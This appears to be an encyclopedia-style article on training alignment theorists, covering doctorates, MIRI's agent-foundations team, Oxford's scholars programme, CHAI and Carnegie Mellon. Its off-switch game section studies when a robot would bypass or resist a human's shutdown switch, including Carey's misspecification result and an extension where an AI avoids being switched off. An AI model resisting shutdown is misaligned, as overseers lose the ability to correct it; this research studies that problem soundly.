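# Efforts to rebuild multi-year theoretical training for AI alignment

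## What a doctorate gives a theorist that alignment research often lacks

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. Researchers define it in several ways, not all of them compatible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives one common definition, that an AI's goals, values and behaviour should all match what its creators or operators intended. Most current work deals only with behaviour, because scientists do not yet know what goals or values, if any, today's systems have.

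Alignment theorists study how anyone could make an AI system pursue intended goals, mainly through definition, proof and argument. Universities have long trained people for this kind of work through doctorates in mathematics or philosophy, which provide several years of pay, a supervisor, courses and a degree. Most alignment theorists have had only some of these. Many entered the field through self-study or a fellowship, a paid research placement that usually lasts about three months. Since 2013, several institutes, universities and charities, and one British government agency, have tried to offer longer training.

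Much of this effort has gone into agent foundations, the branch of alignment theory that seeks exact definitions and theorems about agents and their goals, beliefs and models of the world. An agent here observes its environment, has a model of it and some kind of values, and picks the actions it expects to make the environment better by those values. *Mathematical tools*, a page on the wiki of Dovetail, a small research group, lists dynamical systems, stochastic processes, causal models and computability theory among the mathematics a theory of agents would need.

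Some basic questions remain open. Two from the Alignment Forum's *Agent foundations* page are how a mind can reason about a world too large for it to consider whole, and how it can reason without knowing everything its own beliefs imply. The second problem is called logical uncertainty. For example, the rules of chess are enough in principle to determine the best opening move, but nobody has the computing power to work it out in full. Ordinary probability theory does not help, because it assigns probability one to every logical consequence of what the reasoner already accepts.

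### Why theory gets little feedback from experiments

Researchers who try to make AI more capable can usually tell quickly whether an idea worked. They train a model, score it on a standard test, change the training and repeat. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment has no such loop. Alignment researchers want to know whether a deployed system will act against its makers' intentions, and nobody can safely deploy a dangerous system to find out. They therefore use proxies, such as honesty tests or the behaviour of weaker models, and have to judge how far the results apply to the deployed system.

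In other sciences, later observations correct bad judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues contrast this case with alignment, where the correction might arrive only after someone has released a misaligned system.

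Theorists are further removed from experiment. *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025), an essay on why the field is neither quite mathematics nor quite science, described the daily work as reading mathematics books, pacing around, and trying to formulate and prove theorems. Altair, who writes Dovetail's wiki, saw no use for experiments because the powerful agents in question did not exist and would be too dangerous to build, and the AI models of the day did not show the behaviour that a theory of agents should explain. Altair compared this work to that of Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of computation in 1936 without needing experiments to settle its problems.

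One reader of Altair's essay argued that theorists can test their ideas on human beings and current AI models, and that approaches that ignore observation have almost always failed. The reader added that people remember the elegant mathematics that later proved useful and forget the much larger amount that never did. Another reader replied that thinking came first in some cases, including information theory and Turing's machines, and that most experiments are forgotten too. The first reader seems right about current models, since Altair's claim weakens as AI systems come to act more like agents. But an experimenter still needs a theory exact enough to test, and somebody has to spend years developing one.

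Proof offers some protection along the way, though less than a newcomer might expect. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sorts research by how people evaluate it. The easiest work to judge has a metric that either improves or doesn't. "Normal science", which for Carlsmith includes mathematics, has strong, well-established methods. Conceptual research, typically philosophy, can be evaluated only by people thinking about it, and has a weaker record of agreement and progress.

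Alignment theory is part mathematics and part conceptual research. A competent reader can confirm that a theorem about agents follows from its assumptions, but whether those assumptions describe any real AI system is a conceptual question that the proof does not settle. Beginners therefore rely mainly on other people to keep them from spending three years on the wrong definition. Doctoral programmes bring such people together and pay beginners to stay near them, so the doctorate is a sensible benchmark for other training.

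### The seven conditions

A doctorate supplies seven things that matter for this kind of work: secure years, close supervision, taught foundations, problems of suitable size, expert checking, peers, and a credential that leads to a next post. The list overlaps with what universities tried in order to help more doctoral students finish. Sowell (2008), in *Ph.D. Completion and Attrition*, a presentation for the Council of Graduate Schools in the United States, grouped their measures under selection, mentoring, money, programme environment, research experience and curriculum. Whether the measures worked was not yet known when Sowell presented them, so the overlap is evidence of little more than what universities believed.

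Secure years matter because theory is slow. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) surveys everyone who earns a research doctorate in the US, so its figures exclude people who didn't finish. Its *Mathematics and statistics research doctorate recipients* reports that mathematicians who graduated in 2024 had taken a median of 5.8 years from the start of their doctoral programme. *Humanities research doctorate recipients* gives a median of 7.0 years for philosophy and religious studies combined, or 9.8 years from the start of any graduate study.

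British funders promise less time but state the length at the start. The EPSRC, the research council that funds mathematics, lets universities set a studentship at three to four years, according to *Flexibility for funders* from its parent body, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). A typical length is 3.5 years, as in the University of St Andrews' *Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) Studentship Funding*. For philosophy, the University of Edinburgh's *Arts and Humanities Research Council* page lists at least 3.5 years of funding, with further training options worth six months of stipend. The award covers tuition fees, and UKRI's *Guidance for training grant holders* sets the minimum stipend for 2026–27 at £21,805.

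Theorists without this security have to choose questions that will yield something before the money runs out, and they spend part of each year applying for more. In *Funding and time to degree in the humanities* (2015), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, Rob Townsend of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences reported that humanities students who lived mainly on their own savings or income took almost a year and a half longer to graduate than those on fellowships and assistantships. That gap is large, though people who pay their own way may differ in other respects. The figure to check for any substitute is its guaranteed term, meaning how long a person is promised pay when they join, not counting possible extensions.

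Close supervision is harder to measure. A doctoral student normally has a named academic who meets them regularly, suggests reading and tells them early when an approach is hopeless. A beginner working alone can lose a year to a question that an expert would have recognised as already solved or badly posed. A programme that claims to offer supervision should be able to name a supervisor who has worked on similar problems and state how many hours a week they provide, since a monthly call with a career mentor is not a substitute.

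Doctoral programs in mathematics also teach foundations. American departments usually begin with a year or two of courses and then examine students on them, while British ones expect a master's degree or similar preparation. Agent foundations has no agreed syllabus. Altair, in *About this wiki*, calls the field pre-paradigmatic, meaning that there are very few statements about it that most researchers would accept without changes. Before starting on open problems, a newcomer has to learn several branches of established mathematics and then one group's way of using them. It is useful to compare this onboarding time with the guaranteed term, because someone who needs six months to learn the agenda but is paid for only three will not get to the research.

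A good supervisor also gives a student an open problem that the student can probably solve within the degree, and that will yield a publishable partial result otherwise. By contrast, "How can a mind reason about a world too large for it?" has no obvious starting point, and a student who takes on the whole question may finish with notes but no result. Someone senior has to reduce such questions to manageable problems. Signs that a programme has done this include a written list of open problems, known partial results to build on, and past participants who finished something within their term.

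Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on the right answer, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may differ. Proving a theorem is crisp, while deciding what it implies for alignment is fuzzy. Doctoral students in mathematics get the crisp kind of checking from their supervisor, examiners and journal referees, and philosophy students get long practice in having their definitions attacked. An alignment theorist needs both, because errors in an unchecked proof survive and other people build on them, and a correct theorem may be about nothing of interest if nobody has challenged its definitions. It therefore matters who reads a proof line by line, whether that person is independent of the project, and who is free to say that the definition is wrong.

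Doctoral students get much of their everyday correction from peers. Altair mentions talking to other researchers as the nearest thing to an experiment in agent foundations. A mathematics department has students at every stage within a few doors of each other, and they catch mistakes, share techniques and notice when someone has stopped making progress. Alignment theorists have far fewer such peers. In the researchers' dialogue *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, one speaker cites the few person-hours spent so far as a reason to think the problem might still be tractable. That may be right, but having so few people in the field also leaves a lone theorist with few people to ask. The number of researchers in the same place on neighbouring problems, and how many months they overlap, is a better measure of peer support than the size of a mailing list.

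Finally, a doctorate gives a theorist a credential that universities and employers everywhere recognise. It makes its holder eligible for the postdoctoral and faculty jobs in which theorists continue their work. Someone who spends the same years on private grants may know as much and still be ineligible for those jobs. The best evidence about a programme meant to replace the doctorate is a list of what its former participants did next, including those who left research.

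### Where the doctorate itself falls short

Many doctoral students never finish. In Sowell's data on about 12,000 people who entered programmes between 1992 and 1995, 57% had their doctorate after ten years, 31% had left and the rest were still enrolled. The completion rate was 51% in mathematics and 49% in the humanities. Rates in single departments can be far lower. *A Study of PhD completion rates in the Mathematical Sciences* gives an estimate of 36% for fully funded first-year students at Auburn University, also based on old data.

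Mathematics students tend to leave early, while humanities students stay for years and often still do not graduate. Inside Higher Ed reported that 30.7% of students in mathematics and the physical sciences who started in 1992 had left within four years, against 18.5% in the humanities. Leaving early for a well-paid job may not be a failure. The four-year loss in mathematics and the physical sciences had also fallen to 24.7% for those who started in 1998, so Sowell's completion rates may be too low for students today.

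Completion rates look better in England. Times Higher Education's *PhD completion rates, 2013* (2013) reported the funding council's projection that 72.9% of full-time British and EU students who began in 2010–11 would obtain a degree within seven years, and UKCGE's *Postgraduate research degree qualification rates improving* puts the share who eventually do so at around 80%. Both figures are forecasts that cover all subjects.

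There are fewer statistics on poor supervision. A student usually depends on one supervisor, who may move away, lose interest or turn out to know little about the topic, and in a small department there may be nobody else to ask. Under UKRI's guidance, universities should make sure that supervisors have support, but there is no minimum number of supervision meetings.

Funded places are scarce too, especially in philosophy. The research councils pay for only about a fifth of British doctoral students. According to UKRI's *Training and support within the Future Doctoral Provision Programme*, the arts and humanities council is giving 50 universities three studentships each per year from October 2026. Philosophers compete for these with applicants from every other arts subject. The University of Edinburgh advertised a single philosophy studentship in its open competition for 2026–27.

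The degree also doesn't lead reliably to an academic job. According to NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*, among mathematics and statistics graduates who had a job other than a postdoc arranged in the United States, 73% were going into academia in 2004 and 39% in 2024. The 2024 share was 12 percentage points higher than in 2023. Some of the long decline reflects better offers from industry. But the share of mathematics and statistics graduates with any definite job or postdoc also fell by six points between 2023 and 2024, which is harder to explain by choice.

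### Three marks, tried on a mathematics PhD

Since the doctorate has these faults, a fair comparison has to judge it by the same standard as its substitutes. Each condition gets one of three marks. It is *restored* when everyone who joins a programme can count on enough of it for a beginner to become an independent researcher. It is *partly restored* when only some participants get it, or everyone gets a weaker or shorter version. It is *absent* when participants have to find it elsewhere.

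Pay needs firmer limits than that. It counts as restored if it is guaranteed for at least three years, the bottom of the EPSRC range. Anything from six months up to three years is partial, and a three-month fellowship counts as absent. An open-ended job has no promised length, so its mark has to depend on how long people kept it.

If "restored" is read as "supplied", an ordinary EPSRC studentship in mathematics passes on five conditions. Supervision gets the middle mark because the student is sure to have a supervisor but can't be sure how much time the supervisor will give. The credential also gets the middle mark, because finishing secures the degree but doesn't guarantee a next post.

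| Condition | What to look for | What the mathematics PhD provides | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure years | Months of pay promised on joining | Three to four years, with fees | Restored |
| Close supervision | A named supervisor and hours a week | A named supervisor, no minimum hours | Partly restored |
| Taught foundations | A syllabus, and onboarding time well within the guaranteed term | Courses or a prior master's degree, in settled mathematics | Restored |
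| Problems of suitable size | Listed problems with known partial results | A problem chosen with the supervisor | Restored |
| Expert checking | An independent reader for proofs, and someone to challenge definitions | Supervisor, examiners and journal referees | Restored |
| Peers | Researchers nearby on related problems, and months of overlap | A department with students at every stage | Restored |
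| Credential with a next post | A recognised qualification, and a record of where people went | A degree that employers recognise, but no assured post | Partly restored |

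## Salaried theory posts at MIRI and Oxford, 2013 to 2024

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity in Berkeley, California, employed alignment theorists from 2013 to 2024. It was founded in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders, had assumed that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. He soon gave up that assumption, and by about 2003 the institute was working on alignment instead. In 2013, after several years spent mainly building a community around the subject, MIRI made agent foundations its main focus and began paying people to work on it full time.

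### How MIRI ran its theory team

Workshops were one way to join the team. Abram Demski attended one in 2012 and worked full-time on the team from 2017 to 2024, according to *Understanding Trust*, Demski's later funding request on the donation site Manifund. MIRI also ran a summer fellows programme, in which Demski mentored newcomers. But the core members were already trained. Demski has a doctorate in computer science, and Scott Garrabrant, the team's best-known mathematician, has one in mathematics. The team's results are therefore better evidence about what trained theorists can do with secure pay than about whether a charity can train a theorist from scratch.

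There were few posts. MIRI depended on donations, and in 2016 it tried to raise $750,000. It reported that 251 donors gave $589,248 during the fundraiser and that later gifts made up the shortfall, but it warned that money would still limit hiring in 2017 and 2018. Its standards limited hiring too. In *Why I'm joining Anthropic*, a researcher who left MIRI for that AI company considered MIRI's hiring bar too high and wished the institute would take on more people.

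Those who got in had open-ended jobs. Demski stayed for seven years. Garrabrant was there by 2016 and left only when the team closed.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set up the team and sponsored it within MIRI. Soares, who ran the institute for much of this period, also worked on the mathematics and co-wrote the team's best-known paper. But from 2017, MIRI put most of its effort into a new, engineering-heavy line of alignment research, and the team's work was no longer its main project.

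Around the same time, MIRI began to keep new research private by default because its leaders feared that some results would help other people build dangerous AI. Demski wrote in an August 2024 post, *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, that secretive research lacks the feedback that public research gets, and that this seemed to slow the work significantly. Others at MIRI disagreed. Demski's complaint is plausible because the subject gets little feedback from experiments.

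The theorists had some contact with outside researchers. According to Hirsh's summary of the event, a May 2021 summit on AI safety and applied category theory, a branch of mathematics concerned with how structures fit together, grew out of exchanges between MIRI and the Topos Institute. Some of the team's work was also peer reviewed, including 12 of the 19 academic-style papers that Demski lists. Much of Demski's other writing went onto LessWrong, a discussion forum where well-informed readers could object in the comments but nobody had the job of checking proofs line by line.

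### Logical induction

The clearest product of these salaried posts is *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016). It solves part of the problem of logical uncertainty, which is how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

One of their examples is the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Someone who hasn't computed the digit might reasonably give the claim a 10% chance, but if it is true, standard probability theory requires them to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Earlier writers had proposed relaxing this requirement until someone finds a proof, but that leaves open what the probability should be in the meantime.

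Garrabrant and colleagues answered with an imaginary stock market. Every statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner sets the prices each day, and a price of 10 cents means it considers the statement 10% likely to be true. A slow and reliable process publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published everything that has a proof of at most n characters from the standard axioms of arithmetic. The reasoner has to price statements long before the process reaches them.

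A trader is a procedure for profiting from the reasoner's mistakes. For each day, it produces a rule for buying and selling shares in response to the prices so far. It is efficient if the time it needs to produce the rule for day n grows no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. Its holdings on a given day have a possible value for each way of labelling statements true or false that fits basic logic and the theorems published so far. The trader *exploits* the market if, over time, these possible values have no upper limit but never fall below some fixed amount, so it risks a limited loss for an unlimited gain. A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits its prices.

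This constrains the reasoner's beliefs. Suppose, for example, that it prices a statement at 40 cents and its double negation at 60 cents, although both must be true or both false. One trader in the paper buys and sells a number of shares equal to the price gap in dollars. Here it buys a fifth of a share in the statement for 8 cents and sells a fifth of a share in the double negation for 12 cents. The two payouts cancel, so the trader keeps 4 cents whether or not the statement is true. If a gap of that size kept recurring, the trader's profit would grow without limit, so a logical inductor has to bring the two prices together.

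The price of any single statement must also settle. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter conference version, sketches the proof. If a price swung forever between, say, 30 and 50 cents, a trader could make unlimited money by buying at every low and selling at every high. No efficient trader can do that to a logical inductor, so the swings must die out.

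Many other properties follow by similar reasoning, because any pattern that an efficient procedure can find is a source of profit until the prices reflect it. If a program only ever produces outputs in a certain range, the prices come to reflect that before each run finishes. If the late digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. A statement that the axioms can neither prove nor refute ends up with a price strictly between zero and a dollar. In the limit, the prices obey the ordinary laws of probability. The reasoner also comes to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, which is hard to achieve without paradox.

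Garrabrant and colleagues still had to show that such prices exist and that a computer could calculate them. One obstacle was self-reference, as in a statement that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Traders should buy it below that price, because it is then true, and sell it at 50 cents or above, because it is then false, so no price would satisfy them. Garrabrant and colleagues solved this by requiring every trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between. The algorithm combines the traders into a single "supertrader", adding more of them each day, and looks for prices at which this supertrader has no reason to trade.

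The paper lists 17 properties that people had wanted from a good reasoner about logic. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their criterion to secure only two of them: that a computer can carry out the method, and that nobody can exploit it in practice. Ten more followed as theorems. This is good evidence that the criterion captures part of what it means to reason well, since a criterion designed for two properties would not normally satisfy ten others by luck.

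The results on the other five are less encouraging. One requires the reasoner to approach certainty about a universal claim as it sees more true instances, but no computable method can do this and also be consistent in the limit. The algorithm fails two more because it is not efficient and does not choose which questions are worth thinking about. How well it does on the last two is unclear. Most of the guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. Garrabrant and colleagues called their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

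The history of the result illustrates fairly well what a problem of suitable size looks like. The statistician I. J. Good described the problem in 1950, and the logician Haim Gaifman formalised one of the desired properties in 1964. Demski supplied the framework in 2012, five years before joining the team full time. In 2013 Sawin and Demski proved that some of the desired properties were incompatible, so their successors did not have to look for all of them at once. Demski is not an author of the 2016 paper, but by Demski's account Garrabrant's history of the discovery mentions Demski repeatedly.

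Checking was harder to arrange because the full paper runs to more than 120 pages, much of it proofs. The conference version omits the proofs for lack of space, so a referee who read only that version could judge the definitions and claims but not the derivations.

### Embedded agency and finite factored sets

Demski and Garrabrant set out the wider research problem in *Embedded Agency* (2018), an illustrated series of posts. Much of rational choice theory treats an agent like someone playing a video game, who sits outside the game and acts on it through a controller. A real agent is part of the world it acts on. It is smaller than that world, so it cannot hold a complete model of it, and it is made of the same material, so events in the world can change how it thinks.

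They sorted the resulting puzzles into four groups: how an agent should choose when its choice is part of the world it is predicting, how it can model a world larger than itself, how it can build a more capable successor that keeps its goals, and how it can stop its own parts from working against the whole. Demski considers the series probably the best-known work from those seven years at MIRI. But it mainly describes open problems, and most of them are too large for a newcomer to take on in full.

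Garrabrant's finite factored sets, from 2021, are a way to infer the order of events from statistical patterns. A finite set of possible outcomes is described by factors, such that choosing one value for each factor determines exactly one outcome. Two coin tosses, for example, have four possible outcomes, and the factors are the first coin and the second coin. The *history* of a question is the smallest set of factors that determines its answer. The history of "Did the first coin land heads?" contains only the first coin, and the history of "Did the coins match?" contains both. One question counts as earlier than another if its history lies inside the other's, so whether the first coin landed heads comes before whether the coins matched.

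A theorem links the method to statistics: two questions share no factor exactly when their answers are independent under every probability distribution in which the factors are independent. A researcher who observes which quantities are independent can therefore draw conclusions about which came first. Standard methods for inferring causes usually begin with a fixed list of variables, but Garrabrant's can also include variables that were not on the list, such as whether the coins match.

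### The closure of June 2024

In 2023 MIRI turned to policy and public communication, hoping to persuade governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI. Its theory team stayed for about another year. MIRI then announced in a newsletter that the team would leave at the end of June 2024 and that its members would continue as independent researchers. It said the team was leaving because AI had advanced quickly and Soares and Yudkowsky had grown more pessimistic that this type of work would produce significant results in time.

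MIRI's senior leaders had considered giving the team a different research focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship. In fiscal sponsorship, an established charity takes in donations for a project and handles its administration, as MIRI already did for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. The leaders chose a complete separation instead and did not publicly explain why they rejected sponsorship.

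MIRI expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserves, enough for a little over two years, so it was not short of money. The whole organisation had spent $5.4 million to $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023. Donors went on to support the new strategy, although MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) puts the total from about 350 donors and a matching fund at $3.4 million, well short of a $6 million goal.

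MIRI's former theorists had to raise their own funding. Demski had already lost much of the first half of 2024 to discussions about the team's future, and then to grant applications and a job search. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for the investor Jaan Tallinn, advanced Demski $10,000 but then turned down the full application. Small donations through the website Patreon brought in about $2,000 a month. The largest sum came from a private donor who offered $100,000, but finding a sensible way to transfer it took about six months and some legal fees. Demski had estimated that a year's work would cost $144,000, including health insurance for two people.

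Demski's funding was more stable by January 2026, when *Understanding Trust Project Update* reported grants and donations covering both 2025 and 2026 and began asking for money for 2027. Demski studies when an agent that can modify itself or build a successor will preserve properties such as its safety constraints. Four people joined the project in spring 2025 through AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, and two of them co-authored a paper on the subject. A second paper followed the same year. Before the four joined, Demski knew of nobody else from the old team who was still pursuing that question, so the closure had nearly ended this line of research.

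Sam Eisenstat, another member of the team, found more money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program. MIRI was to receive half on the programme's behalf, although a year earlier it had decided against sponsoring the team as a group. Soares and Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, were among the evaluators in the track that recommended $251,000 of the total, but the published figures do not show how either rated the programme.

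The list has no grant under Garrabrant's name, but Garrabrant continued to publish. *Factored space models* (2024), written with Eisenstat and others, develops the earlier work on factored sets into a way of relating causes in a detailed description of a system to causes in a simplified one.

The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) also tried to give the group a new home, applying to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. The fund's 2025 recommendations include $165,000 and $79,000 for two AFFINE projects. That is not enough to employ a team for several years, and the researchers mostly kept applying for money separately. AFFINE later focused on newcomers. *AFFINE a retrospective* argues that most programmes expect results within months, which pushes people who might do foundational work towards smaller problems with quicker answers.

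### Failed research or a changed forecast

One could see the closure as a judgment on the research. Later in 2024 MIRI wrote that alignment research, its own and other people's, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". Eight years after its discovery, logical induction was still mainly a tool for other theorists. Demski, who believes in the work, accepts that progress on self-modification has been slow and that research this abstract often takes decades to reach an application. MIRI continued to support some other alignment research after the team left, so its leaders had not given up on all technical work, but they had less hope for this kind.

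But MIRI's leaders attributed the closure to a lack of time. In a poll of most MIRI researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast put artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, nine years away. GPT-4 and its predecessor had impressed some of them more than they expected. The newsletter that announced the closure also called some of the team's work "stellar", which may have been polite but suggests that the leaders did not think the mathematics was bad. MIRI did admit in December 2020 that its engineering-heavy research programme of 2017 had largely failed, but that programme was separate from the work of Garrabrant's team.

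The changed forecast explains more, because the leaders judged the research "too slow" against a deadline they had moved closer. If they had expected powerful AI in 2060, they might well have kept the team for another decade on the same results. The research was still part of the reason, since the leaders would have found it much harder to let the team go if its theorems had already applied to the AI systems of 2024.

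Work since then has moved a little in that direction. Separate neural networks often develop similar internal representations, and researchers would like to know why. In *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, Eisenstat (2026) studied models that explain observations with hidden variables, and proved that if two such models meet certain conditions from information theory, their hidden variables must approximately match. Demski's current hope for the field rests mostly on Eisenstat's theory of concepts. The theorem is about idealised models, and researchers still have to find out how closely trained networks meet its conditions, but it addresses something people can observe in existing AI.

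### Two-year posts at Oxford

The University of Oxford hosted a shorter version of the salaried research post. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute there in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects, including the risks from AI. From 2018 its Research Scholars Programme, directed by the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, hired early-career researchers from many disciplines on two-year salaries. They had wide freedom to explore before settling on a question. Scholars could ask the institute's senior researchers for advice, but because they weren't writing a thesis, they had no supervisor responsible for helping them finish one.

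That freedom suited people still deciding what to work on, but it was less suitable for a beginner in alignment theory, who would have had to learn the mathematics alone and find a manageable problem within two years. MIRI's theorists at least worked on a shared set of problems with colleagues who knew what had already failed.

The Oxford programme ended when its host institute closed on 16 April 2024, eleven weeks before MIRI's theorists lost their jobs. According to the closing statement on the institute's website, the Faculty of Philosophy, its parent body, froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020. A programme that depends on new intakes cannot last long under such a freeze. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The statement attributes the closure to administrative difficulties with the faculty, so the closure is not evidence about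 the value of two-year research posts.

| Condition | MIRI's theory team | Mark | Oxford's Research Scholars Programme | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure years | Open-ended jobs, which Demski held for seven years and Garrabrant for about eight | Restored | Two-year salaries | Partly restored |
| Close supervision | Two senior sponsors, with other priorities after 2017 | Partly restored | Advice from senior staff, no thesis supervisor | Partly restored |
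| Taught foundations | Workshops and a summer programme | Partly restored | No syllabus in alignment theory | Absent |
| Problems of suitable size | Open problems with partial results to build on | Restored | Scholars found their own | Absent |
| Expert checking | Colleagues and some referees, with much work kept private | Partly restored | Colleagues, mostly from other fields | Partly restored |
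| Peers | Several theorists on related problems for years | Restored | Other scholars, on unrelated problems | Partly restored |
| Credential with a next post | No degree and no arranged next post | Absent | An Oxford post on a CV, but no degree | Partly restored |

MIRI's score for secure years is generous, because it is based on how long two people stayed, and neither was promised that much time when they joined. When a university closes a department, it normally still has to arrange for its doctoral students to finish their degrees. MIRI's theorists had no comparable protection, and a little over a month after the team closed, Demski was asking the public for donations.

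## University centres and multi-year PhD funding since 2016

Alignment theorists can get multi-year training most directly by doing a doctorate. A student who writes a thesis on alignment is also less exposed to a change in one charity's strategy than MIRI's theorists were. The difficulty is finding a professor who will supervise the thesis. Groups at three American universities supervise such theses, and all three are based in computer science rather than mathematics or philosophy. Charities also fund individual students, who choose where to study.

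### Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI

The oldest of the three is the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, founded it in 2016. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large American funder of AI risk work, gave about $5.6 million over five years to launch it. The centre was still active in 2026, when it planned to invite about 250 people to its tenth annual workshop (*10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop*, 2026).

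CHAI's *Our People* page lists 20 doctoral students and seven research fellows, most of them postdocs. Some entries are years old (one student who started in 2021 still appears as a second-year), so the current number may be lower. About a third of the students mention some theoretical work. Bhaskar Mishra and Hanlin Zhu study the theory of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and Anand Siththaranjan hopes to build a theoretical foundation for AI that collaborates safely with people. Most of the other students design and test methods, such as ways for AI to learn what people want. Agent foundations work is rare at CHAI, and the clearest link to it is Andrew Critch, a former MIRI research fellow who works at CHAI part-time and is interested in logical uncertainty.

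The thirteen former doctoral students listed with both start and end dates stayed between four and seven years. Rohin Shah started in 2014 on program synthesis (getting computers to write programs) and moved to CHAI only in the fourth year. A three-month fellowship would be too short for someone to change subject partway through and still finish something. Several students, including Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, had first been interns at the centre, which gave their future supervisors a chance to see them work.

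### The off-switch game

In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student at CHAI, published a small model of whether a robot would let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell's three advisers, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell, were co-authors. The model addressed an old worry that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stay on, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

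The game has one robot, one human and one proposed action. The action is worth U to the human, and U may be negative. The robot's objective is to maximise U, but it has only a probability distribution over U, while the human knows its value. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth zero), or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

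Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, the human will allow the good action and block the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore waits, even though it expects the human to switch it off 40% of the time. It has no reason to disable the switch, because the human will press it only when the action would have done harm.

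This holds for any distribution. Waiting is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero, which can't be less than either the plain average of U or zero. Waiting is worth strictly more than both whenever the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. If the robot is certain the action is good, waiting and acting are worth the same, so it gains nothing by leaving the switch alone.

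The answer changes because real people make mistakes. Suppose the values are still +10 and −10, p is the robot's probability that the action is good, and e is the chance that the human makes the wrong decision. The expected value is 20p − 10 for acting at once and 10p − 10e for waiting. Waiting is better only if e is less than 1 − p, so the robot defers only while it considers the human less likely to be wrong than itself. At p = 0.6, it accepts a human who errs up to 40% of the time. At p = 0.95, it prefers to bypass the switch even if the human errs only 10% of the time, because acting is worth 9 and waiting 8.5.

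Critics objected that the result depends entirely on the robot's uncertainty, which shrinks as the robot learns. This is fairly harmless if the robot learns the truth, but Ryan Carey, then at MIRI, showed that a mistake by the programmers could leave the robot with no reason to obey a shutdown command. If they gave it a list of things people might care about and left out privacy, a person who kept switching the robot off to protect their privacy would look to the robot like someone who makes a lot of errors. As the robot observed more, it would become surer of this and less willing to defer.

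Programmers could respond by having the robot consider a much wider range of possibilities and preventing it from becoming certain. But they would have to specify the robot's beliefs well enough that the truth is always among those possibilities, which is about as hard as the original problem. The objection is sound, but the theorem still implies that a robot has a reason to accept correction if its doubt about what people want is well founded.

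Later students also extended the game. As an intern at CHAI, Andrew Garber worked with Scott Emmons, who did a doctorate under Russell, on cases where the AI observes more than the human. In the version they published with colleagues, an AI that serves a perfectly rational human sometimes avoids being switched off because it knows something the human doesn't. In autumn 2026 Roth taught the original result to graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania in the course *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, which also covers Arrow's impossibility theorem on voting.

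### Game theory at Carnegie Mellon

The Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) works on subjects closer to those of MIRI's old theory team. Carnegie Mellon University announced in February 2022 that Vincent Conitzer would return from Duke University to lead it. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements*, the foundation gave the lab $500,000 and the Center on Emerging Risk Research gave it $3 million. The lab recruits postdocs and doctoral students, and the doctoral students enter through the university's computer science programme.

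Nearly all of the lab's core work is theory. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prof Vincent Conitzer*, Conitzer argues that designers can make AI agents fundamentally unlike human ones, and that researchers' intuitions about games and decisions then start to fail. One example, which predates the lab, is a prisoner's dilemma played by programs that can read each other's code. In the ordinary game, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The programs can avoid this outcome if each contains the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect". Neither side gains by rewriting its program, because the other would then defect.

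The foundation's $500,000 grant ran from 2021 to 2025, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation, so the lab has only recently passed the planned end of its first grant. Carnegie Mellon also hosted a 2026 conference on agent foundations.

### Complexity theory at Austin

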